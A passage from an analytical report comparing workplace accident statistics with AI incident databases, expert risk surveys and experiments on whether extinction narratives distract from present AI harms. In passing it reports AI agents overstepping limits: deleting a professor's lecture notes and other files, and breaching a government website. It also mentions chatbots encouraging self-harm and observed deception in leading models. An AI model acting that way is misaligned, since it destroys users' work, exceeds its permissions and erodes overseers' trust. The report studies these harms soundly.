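Yorio and Moore found a pattern closer to a triangle when they measured severity by lost and restricted days. After adjusting for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. The odds were 1.75 times as high for mines with 17 to 100 days, and there was no clear difference for mines with 1 to 16. Yorio and Moore chose these bands after trying several, which may make the increase look more regular than it is.

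The researchers concluded that mines with fewer minor incidents should expect fewer deaths, though how many fewer is unknown. The data support this only partly, because the models did not adjust for the type of mine. Nearly half of the sample were sand and gravel operations, which seldom have a roof that could fall, and underground mines may have both more roof falls and more deaths. The study shows that some minor incidents help identify dangerous mines, but it can't show that preventing minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, at those mines would prevent deaths.

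### Dutch accidents sorted by hazard

A different approach is to compare small and large accidents of the same kind. The Dutch government paid for a database, Storybuilder, that records each accident as a chain of failed safeguards. The *StoryBuilder User Manual* (2012), from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, describes about 23,000 accidents that labour inspectors had investigated, sorted into 36 hazards such as being struck by a moving vehicle. By 2018, the database covered more than 30,000 workplace accidents and 330 releases of hazardous substances (Bellamy, *The use of the STORYBUILDER database*, 2018).

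Linda Bellamy, who helped develop the database, concluded in 2015 that studying less severe accidents can help prevent the worst ones, but only within the same type of hazard. A company can learn about fatal falls from falls that broke an arm, and about chemical explosions from small leaks.

Data from chemical sites support the claim about leaks. Bellamy compared the safeguards that failed in 118 accidents at Dutch sites with those in 64 refinery accidents from the European Union's register of major accidents. The two sets matched closely across 18 types of failure, with a correlation of 0.85. Only about a tenth of the Dutch releases in the database were serious enough for the European register, so lesser releases seem to have much the same direct causes as major ones. Bellamy also examines the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, where control of a chemical reaction and control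 of the temperature both failed. The database has 18 cases in which control of a reaction failed, and temperature control also failed in three of them.

Of 312 accidents with hazardous substances, only three killed anyone and 209 had no victims, so injury records would miss most of the accidents.

The Dutch workplace data come from inspectors' investigations of fairly serious accidents. Researchers can use them to test whether broken bones and deaths have similar causes, but the data include few of the small cuts and bruises that fill an employer's own records.

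### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from combining different hazards. Hallowell and colleagues used all recordable injuries, so a cut that needed four stitches counted as much as a fall from a roof. Most recordable injuries come from hazards that rarely kill, and counting them all together can hide any link between minor and fatal falls. Yorio and Moore also combined hazards, but most of their harmless events involved a single hazard that often kills.

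The two studies also compared different things. Hallowell and colleagues looked at how injury rates changed over time within ten companies, each of which probably ran many sites. Yorio and Moore compared thousands of individual mines, some of which stay more dangerous than others for years. Such lasting differences are easier to detect than a brief rise in one company's risk, which chance can easily hide. So the mines with the most incidents can also have the most deaths, even though a month with few injuries at a construction company does not predict fewer deaths there.

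Earlier research is also divided. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes for serious and lesser accidents, and another, on British railways, that found the same causes for both. Bellamy's rule explains most of these results better than either the triangle or an outright rejection of it. Minor incidents help predict deaths from the same hazard but are of little use in predicting deaths from others.

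### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. For hours they pumped liquid into a tall tower while almost none flowed out. The level gauge wrongly showed the liquid falling, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower overfilled, and liquid ran through relief pipes into an old vent stack and burst out of the top. It formed a cloud of vapour that exploded, probably ignited by an idling truck. Fifteen people died, all in or near temporary offices that BP had placed close to the unit, and about 180 were injured.

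Hazards such as a faulty gauge or a badly placed office don't cause minor injuries, but the refinery had other warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in earlier years, and that the level in the tower had run high during most start-ups. Managers had not investigated these events. An injury rate counts only people who get hurt, so a release that injures no one does not affect it.

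BP appointed a panel under James Baker, a former American secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Managers took falling injury rates as a sign that these dangers were under control. The panel did not think this mistake was unique to BP. It concluded that a good system for preventing ordinary injuries does not guarantee a good system for process safety (Clay, Garcia and colleagues, 2020, *Occupational Safety & Process Safety*).

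One explosion doesn't show how often refineries with good injury records are dangerous. There are also reasons to expect some connection between minor injuries and disasters. Clay and colleagues, most of whom work for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, point out that badly run organisations tend to do many things badly, and that a cut in staff or money can affect the risk of both. But a refinery can prevent minor injuries with better gloves and goggles and still leave broken gauges unrepaired.

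Three cases from the regulator's files show that injury records reveal some process safety problems and miss others. At a chemical factory, a man apparently fell from a roof and broke a rib, an accident that could have happened in any industry. At a whisky distillery, a broken sight glass let out about 2,000 litres of strong alcohol near electric lights. The alcohol didn't ignite and nobody was hurt, so an injury record would not have included the leak. In the third case, two workers breathed chlorine after it had flowed backwards through the water pipes, a fault that several formal hazard studies had missed. The company argued that it would not have had to report the leak if nobody had been injured. The regulator disagreed, but Clay and colleagues think the regulator might never have heard of the fault without the injuries.

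Injury reports therefore contain some information about major hazards, but it is biased towards hazards in places where people work. This makes maintenance mistakes look more important than they are, and design faults and equipment that nobody visits look less important.

### Tracking events that could have killed

Many companies now look separately for small events that could have killed or permanently disabled someone. Safety professionals call these outcomes serious injuries and fatalities, or SIFs. The trade magazine ISHN's definition covers deaths, injuries that would probably kill without immediate treatment, and lasting harm such as amputation or paralysis. An event has SIF potential if it could cause one of these outcomes. A paper cut has no SIF potential, even if it becomes infected and goes into the records.

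Manuele describes a case that shows why this distinction is useful. Workers occasionally got a small shock from a damaged tray of electrical cables. Nobody acted on the requests for repairs, the workers got used to the shocks, and eventually one worker was electrocuted. Each shock was a trivial injury from a hazard that could kill. Although Manuele rejects Heinrich's ratio, the case is close to Heinrich's original description of a series of accidents of the same kind, one of which has a very bad outcome.

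The practice has spread through several industries. The Campbell Institute, part of America's National Safety Council, has proposed redesigning the triangle and recommends separate programmes to prevent serious injuries and deaths. The INGAA Foundation (2024), which represents companies that build gas pipelines, wants its members to rely less on the recordable injury rate and to share measures that give earlier warning. Construction Executive's *Why the Total Recordable Incident Rate Doesn’t Tell the Whole Safety Story* (2025) advises building firms to investigate every event that could have caused a serious injury or death as carefully as a recordable injury. Nuclear regulators do this more formally, calculating how close each precursor came to a disaster.

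Some companies look for dangerous work before anything goes wrong. Manuele reviewed more than 1,000 investigation reports and found that many serious injuries happened during unusual jobs near sources of high energy. Companies can plan these jobs in advance, for example when a crew has to replace an 800-pound motor on a platform 18 feet up. They can also ask workers which tasks could seriously hurt someone.

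The best statistical support for tracking harmless events comes from the mines, where roof falls and other such events still predicted deaths when ordinary injuries no longer did. The effect was small. Each event was associated with about 2 per cent higher odds of a death, and this may partly reflect the type of mine. The Dutch evidence on leaks also supports tracking. Neither study tested whether companies that track such events go on to have fewer deaths than similar companies that don't.

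Tracking only the injuries that could have killed also makes the problem of small numbers worse. If a quarter of the injuries at the 200-worker site were of this kind, the site would average one a year and have none in 37 per cent of years. Adding near misses gives managers more to learn from, but the total then depends on how many of them people report.

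## What databases of AI incidents record

Most companies that build or use AI don't have to report accidents the way American mines do, so records of the harm AI does rely largely on the news. Researchers mostly use the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and MIT's tracker. The three work in different ways, so their counts aren't interchangeable.

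### From news story to database entry

People send news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to do with them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors send in stories they happen to read.

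*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm need not be severe. A court filing with invented citations can qualify even if the lawyers later correct it, but a chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people normally doesn't. Editors also exclude forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and errors caught in testing from the incident list, though they may file some separately as "issues".

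One event can produce many news stories, so the database records reports and incidents separately. In May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, roughly four for each incident (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). If a regulator opens an inquiry into a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, editors add notice of the inquiry to the existing entry. They can also treat a coordinated campaign as one incident. Under the guide, they should not create an entry for every post, image or transaction, so a scam that robbed thousands of people may count as one incident.

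The OECD's automated monitor takes its stories from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then pick out the relevant events. They label actual harms as incidents and potential dangers as hazards, following the definitions in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024).

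This method produces far more entries. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, some 600 more than three weeks earlier. That increase is four times the number of incidents the AI Incident Database added in the three months from May to July.

Many of the OECD's entries are hazards, which involve no harm. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards earlier in 2026, so more than a third of the entries were hazards. One hazard from December is a warning by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. Another is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit. Even a small harm can count as an incident. In one, the AI model Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor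 got back.

MIT takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database rather than collecting its own. A language model reads the reports there, sorts each incident into a category and rates its severity. Any gap in that database is therefore also a gap in MIT's figures.

### Counts by type of harm

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the most detailed recent breakdown, based on the 1,498 incidents in MIT's data as of 10 June 2026.

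| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Some of these categories describe the cause of an incident, and others describe the harm. "Malicious actors" describes a cause, so it could include both a deepfake video that cheats a pensioner out of money and one that damages a politician's reputation.

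*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection. It separates causes from harms, recording every cause that applied and up to two harms for each incident. Malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 incidents, compared with 56 in which a system presented false information as fact. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 incidents, followed by political manipulation, with 95. Only nine incidents involved physical harm, and five of those involved loss of life.

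Most of the people harmed had never used the system. They were the subjects of fake pornography, for example, or the targets of a scam. A company that tests only whether its chatbot gives users good answers would miss many of the recorded harms.

When a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. Their totals therefore mix actual and potential severity, which should make serious harms look more common than they were.

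### What the severity ratings mean

MIT rates each incident separately for every type of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The June data covered ten types, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13, including psychological harm. Giudici and colleagues found that 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents were rated level 1 for direct financial harm, and 10 were rated level 5. Ratings for direct physical harm were even more concentrated at the low end of the scale.

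MIT's lowest level for financial harm, which covers 1,166 incidents, includes both small losses and incidents with no reported financial harm. A wrongful arrest or a racist chatbot reply would normally get a 1 for financial harm if nobody mentioned money. The ratings show that catastrophic financial harm is rare among recorded incidents, but we can't use them to work out how common small losses are, because an incident with a small loss can get the same score as one with none.

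The levels also compress large differences in harm. In the rows that Giudici and colleagues reproduce, an incident that harmed warehouse workers is rated 2 for direct physical harm, while one that harmed an airliner's passengers and crew is rated 4. The gap between 2 and 4 could represent a few injuries or hundreds of deaths. Giudici and colleagues therefore treat the levels as ordered categories and do not add them up, though they do convert them into scores to rank types of harm.

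MIT reports that its language model's ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is limited reassurance, because the two reviewers in MIT's pilot agreed only weakly. Broad patterns, such as the heavy concentration at level 1, should hold even if many ratings are wrong. However, another rater might score the ten cases at level 5 quite differently.

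### Deaths, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The airliner entry, Incident 3 in the AI Incident Database, covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in total. In both, an automated flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, according to The Seattle Times' *Pilots struggled against Boeing’s 737 MAX control system* (2018). The later Ethiopian Airlines crash, which the database records as a variant of the same incident, killed all 157 people on board.

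Nobody seems to have published a total of the deaths in the database, so the Boeing entry's share is uncertain, but a rough calculation suggests that it is very large. About 1 per cent of Li and colleagues' incidents involved loss of life. If the same were true of the other 1,497 incidents in MIT's data, and each fatal one killed one person, they would add about 15 deaths, and the Boeing entry would account for 96 per cent of the total. If one in ten of the others were fatal, the Boeing entry would still account for 70 per cent.

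This estimate could be badly wrong if even one other entry involved a similar number of deaths, as an entry about an AI system that picked military targets might. It also depends on what counts as AI. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) classes MCAS as an AI system because it makes automated decisions from sensor data. A stricter definition might exclude it, which would reduce the number of incidents by one and might reduce the number of deaths by more than half.

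Financial losses are harder to total. The OECD's monitor includes a British fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid, and a scam in Turkey in which several people sent money to someone imitating their friends on WhatsApp. The £154 million is the size of the bid and doesn't measure what investors lost, and the entry for the Turkish scam gives no amount. The monitor also mentions Aschenbrenner's $500 trillion, which would have to be left out of a total because nobody has lost that money.

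### Several entries for one event

The OECD has at least two entries for the Boeing crashes. *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020) appeared in February and concerns allegations that Boeing employees had misled regulators. The other dates from June 2020, when regulators were demanding design changes. Both describe the same two crashes, so adding up the deaths in every entry would count all 346 people twice.

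Mengesha and colleagues explain that this happens because the OECD's software looks for related stories within a rolling four-day window, so a story that appears later may become a separate event. Disasters are especially prone to this because inquiries, lawsuits and anniversaries keep them in the news for years, while a stolen password seldom gets a second story.

The software can also split a single day's news into overlapping entries. On 1 December 2026 the monitor listed an attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. Another entry with the same date combined what appears to be the same attack with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

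Chatbots and suicide are the clearest example of how much it matters which count is used. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They searched the OECD's monitor for matching entries, removed duplicates and general articles, and then estimated the true number from other sources.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
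|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Distinct individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |

The number of entries rose almost tenfold, while the estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. People had three times as many of these conversations, so the share that went wrong fell from about 60 to 33 per cent.

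The figures in the two lower rows are rough estimates. The researchers started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with OpenAI's figures on how often its models responded badly, and assumed that other companies' chatbots and users were similar. Their simulation, which allowed for the uncertainty, gave a 59 per cent chance that use had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 per cent chance that harm per conversation was rising, whether or not use was. In the remaining cases the trend was too weak to classify.

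The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but counting its entries gives the same weight to incidents of very different scale. The researchers' software found 12 matches there for 2025. Six were about individuals. Two others brought the estimated number of harmful conversations to between 10,014 and 110,025. One of these was based on an OpenAI statement about its users, and the other on chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide.

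### Trends in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's trend figures have a similar problem because they follow news coverage. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk on the monitor, reported that incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI news events. The monitor's website now reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. Harm could be growing in either case, because news about AI products, investments and laws has also grown.

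The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news stories into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares have risen, some have declined and others have fluctuated. A theme's share can fall because journalists have moved on to newer topics, even if the harm has not lessened. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 (OECD, *Event Registry data*), so a change in the shares around that date may be due to the new method rather than to AI.

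These trends still measure public attention fairly directly, so they are a better guide to what people are hearing about than to how often harms occur.

### Harms that rarely become entries

An event enters a database only if someone notices the harm, realises that AI was involved, writes it down and tells someone who will publish it, and the database then picks up the story. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the losses at each step compound. If half the cases that reached each step passed it, about 3 per cent would appear in the database.

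The cases that reach incident databases tend to be sudden, dramatic and clearly connected to AI, with victims who speak English and have the means to complain. A chatbot reply that shocks people and goes viral will probably become an entry. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant has the resources to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

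Harms can also become too common to be news. A local paper will report the first voice-cloning scam in town but probably not the fiftieth. AI scams in general have not yet reached that point, since the AI Incident Database (2026) reports that deepfake scams are still prominent in the press and therefore among its new entries. Even so, entries can't keep pace with a crime that software repeats thousands of times a day. For a harm as widespread as fake sexual images made without consent, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of how many people have experienced it.

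Harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation, have no single event to record, and MIT warns that its severity scale leaves them out. The OECD does list some, with entries for 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and for a German official's forecast that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. But each of these appears as one entry, as does a faked photograph of an actress.

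Companies know of problems that outsiders never hear about. Li and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to publish what goes wrong during design and testing, and that employees who use AI without permission have good reason to hide it. Even where the law requires reports of serious incidents, regulators generally don't have to publish them.

These gaps probably hide more small harms than large ones. A plane crash will make the news even if nobody submits a form, but a patient may never learn that an AI note-taker falsely recorded drug use in their medical file. One Australian patient did find out, and her case is now in the AI Incident Database. As with cuts in a laboratory, minor AI harms probably outnumber disasters by even more than they do in the records.

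Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of what the database misses. They add that a lack of records for a sector or country is not evidence that no incidents happened there. People on all sides of AI policy debates who cite the databases often need both warnings.

### Past incidents and catastrophe

One confirmed case in a database of past harm shows that a type of incident can happen, but it isn't enough to estimate how often it will. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian health department website. The OECD's entry on the breach reports that the prime minister later announced a new AI regulator.

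Entries can also show how a harm happened, which may help prevent a worse one of the same kind. Like records of workplace accidents, they are much less informative about other kinds of hazard. The 567 incidents of malicious use are good evidence about fraud and may shed some light on larger crimes, but they are weak evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system. An agent that exceeds its instructions and deletes files is closer to that hazard, even when the damage is trivial. The AI Incident Database reported a marked cluster of incidents involving agents in early 2026.

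The rules for entries leave out some of the most informative events. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, a near harm generally requires something outside the system to have prevented the damage. Editors can record a case where a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Yet an engineer estimating the chance of a disaster would want to know how often the last safeguard had to work. Errors that companies catch in testing are missing for a similar reason. The OECD's hazards don't make up for these omissions, because many of them are forecasts and opinions about what might go wrong.

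The absence of a catastrophe from the records is weak evidence about its probability. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, four years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 53 per cent. Yearly chances of zero and 10 per cent would both be consistent with the record.

Even this weak limit holds only if the danger stayed the same throughout the four years. That is a safer assumption for a mine, whose roof changes little from year to year, than for an AI product. Atherton and McGregor caution that an AI product can change substantially while keeping its name, so a system from 2022 and one with the same name in 2026 may have little in common.

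## Surveys and experiments on attention to AI catastrophe

In the surveys, attention to AI catastrophe varies by group. Catastrophe ranks high among the worries of people who specialise in AI risk, but the public is more concerned about present harms, and the people who build AI models hardly write about catastrophe at all. Many writers assume that public attention is on something other than the fraud, faked images and faulty systems that fill the records of AI harm, but the records alone don't show this. *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025), for instance, asserts that academic work and public debate mostly repeat dramatic ideas about AI, including superintelligence and extinction, but doesn't measure whether they do.

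### What worries specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. One question gave everyone a list of 24 types of AI risk and asked them to choose the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030.

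| Type of risk | Specialists who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence campaigns | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

Just over a quarter of the specialists chose the most popular risk, only about twice the 12.5 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. The list also mixes risks that fit the usual idea of a disaster, such as weapons, with present harms such as disinformation, which already has many entries in the incident databases. The separate category for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes did not make the top five, although "dangerous capabilities" partly overlaps with it.

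In another question, the specialists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew well. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

But that definition doesn't require a single disaster. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. Millions of small frauds could add up to a "catastrophe". A specialist who thought false information might do catastrophic harm could have been picturing one terrible event or many minor ones, and the answers don't show which.

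Concern and severity did not always match. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the specialists' concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been swayed by what was most noticeable outside their own field, or may have cared about things the severity scale left out.

The sample probably over-represents people who worry about AI. The researchers could track responses for 826 invitees, of whom 163 took part. Others nominated themselves, and people who fear AI have more reason to volunteer for a study of its risks. Almost four-fifths of participants came from Europe or North America. The results describe people who work on AI risk, and AI researchers in general may have different priorities.

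### What developers and researchers write down

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, studied risks that people had already put in writing instead of surveying them about their worries. They collected about 460,000 model cards (developers' published descriptions of their models) from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from the cards and sorted them by type. The team compared these with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, which represent researchers' views, and with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025.

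| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxic content and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Catastrophe does not dominate the developers' or the researchers' list. AI pursuing its own goals, which counts as a system failure here, makes up less than 1 per cent of the developers' mentions and less than 1 per cent of the incidents. It can't make up most of the researchers' list either, because the 40 per cent that includes it also covers discrimination, toxic content and ordinary malfunctions. Slow social damage, such as inequality and pollution, stands out in the researchers' list compared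 with the incidents. Rao and colleagues consider this emphasis far-sighted because such harms take years to appear.

The largest gap for developers concerns crime. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15 per cent of incidents, but all malicious use makes up only 4 per cent of what developers mention. One video model's card warns that it "outputs realistic faces", which would not help anyone prevent a deepfake scam. The gap may have grown since. Malicious actors caused 38 per cent of incidents in MIT's data for June 2026, although MIT's different method of sorting incidents could explain part of the rise.

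These shares are a rough guide to attention. Only 14 per cent of the model cards had a section on risk, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. Many of the rest were copies, so a few widely copied warnings strongly affect the developers' shares. The researchers' shares come from frameworks, which normally list a risk such as fraud once, however common it is, so there is no reason to expect these shares to match a count of events. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook malicious use, but the evidence is much stronger for developers (4 per cent against 22) than for researchers (17 against 22).

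### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within weeks, *Nature* replied with an editorial telling readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts.

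*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two reasons. The first is that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru suspected that warnings about AI were a diversion, since some of the people giving them were also investing heavily in it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that people should concentrate on the harm AI already does.

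One specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. This is close to the availability heuristic. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears about threats to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

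People who say that talk of extinction is a distraction may mean that it makes the public care less about present harms, or that it changes what governments, companies and funders do. Either could be true without the other. Experiments have tested the effect on the public, but the evidence about governments and funders is mostly examples.

### Experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and political views.

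Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three questions: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

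As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale (0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third). If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
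|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| AI's capacity to cause them (1–10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven differences are increases. The researchers registered 69 predictions in advance, and with so many tests a few results will look convincing by luck. After they corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 in the first study was clearly more than chance.

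The only sign of distraction in the table is a decrease in the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. After the correction, the result narrowly missed the usual standard for significance. But the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of just one, found a small increase. Together the two results suggest an effect close to zero.

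In the third study, people in every group, including those who had just read five headlines about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Their main worries included bias, misinformation and job losses.

People rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of immediate harms such as biased decisions, even though a catastrophe could kill everyone. The scale stopped at 10, so someone who gave job losses an 8 had little room to rate extinction higher. The ratings therefore can't show how much worse people think extinction would be, or whether their concern is proportional to the expected loss.

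These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which reading about extinction makes people shrug at bias and fraud. They leave several other versions untested:

- Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas real coverage continues for years.
- They could give every risk a high rating. An editor with one front page or a funder with one grant has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about a petition, but their article bases its test of distraction on the separate ratings.
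- All of them were American or British. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the extinction debate reflects the fears of wealthy countries, while misinformation, which has already done damage in Kenya, matters more in poorer ones.
- They were members of the public. A legislator hears from lobbyists as well as reading the news, and may respond quite differently.

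### Legislators and funders

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that concern about AI catastrophe had distracted powerful people from other AI harms, and found few. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, partly because it ignored the dangers of smaller ones. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Internet search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown since warnings of extinction became common, and organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funding.

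Newsom's decisions count against the claim that catastrophe controls the political agenda, but he is only one governor. The figures on searches and funding are weaker evidence than they look, because interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Work on present harms could have grown and still received less money or attention than it would have without the talk of extinction. To detect that, researchers would need to compare similar funders or legislatures that had heard different amounts about extinction. One of the paper's authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A critic might have chosen different examples, though that doesn't make the paper's examples wrong.

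The paper argues more generally that attention is not a fixed sum. Someone who starts to worry about house fires does not usually stop worrying about burglars, and may become more interested in home safety overall. The increases in Hoes and Gilardi's table fit this idea, though most of them are too small to be sure of. The idea works less well for institutions, because a parliamentary committee that spends its only afternoon on superintelligence can't also spend it on benefit fraud. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs, such as when removing biased and toxic material from training data may help with present harms but, on some views, do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

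Policies can conflict even when there is enough attention for both problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe such a conflict in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies makes sense if the main danger is uncontrollable superintelligence, but it also concentrates power, which makes things worse if the main danger is people and companies using AI to exploit others. Making models freely available would reduce the second danger but increase the first. A government that prioritized the wrong danger could therefore do harm, which is a more serious objection to the focus on extinction than reduced news coverage of other problems.

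### How much weight to give a danger with no record

People who defend the attention to catastrophe argue that past incidents are a poor guide to a technology whose abilities keep changing. By the rule of three, four years without a chatbot catastrophe exclude only very high risks, and they are even weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, add that an existential catastrophe is irreversible. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied each crash, but nobody would be left to study an extinction, so people would have to prevent it without that kind of evidence.

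This is a sound reason not to wait for incidents, but it doesn't show how much to spend. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that the same reasoning applies to an alien invasion, which governments don't prepare for. Anyone who wants AI catastrophe to get more attention than an alien invasion needs some reason to think it is more likely. There are at least partial reasons, including the deception researchers have already observed in leading models.

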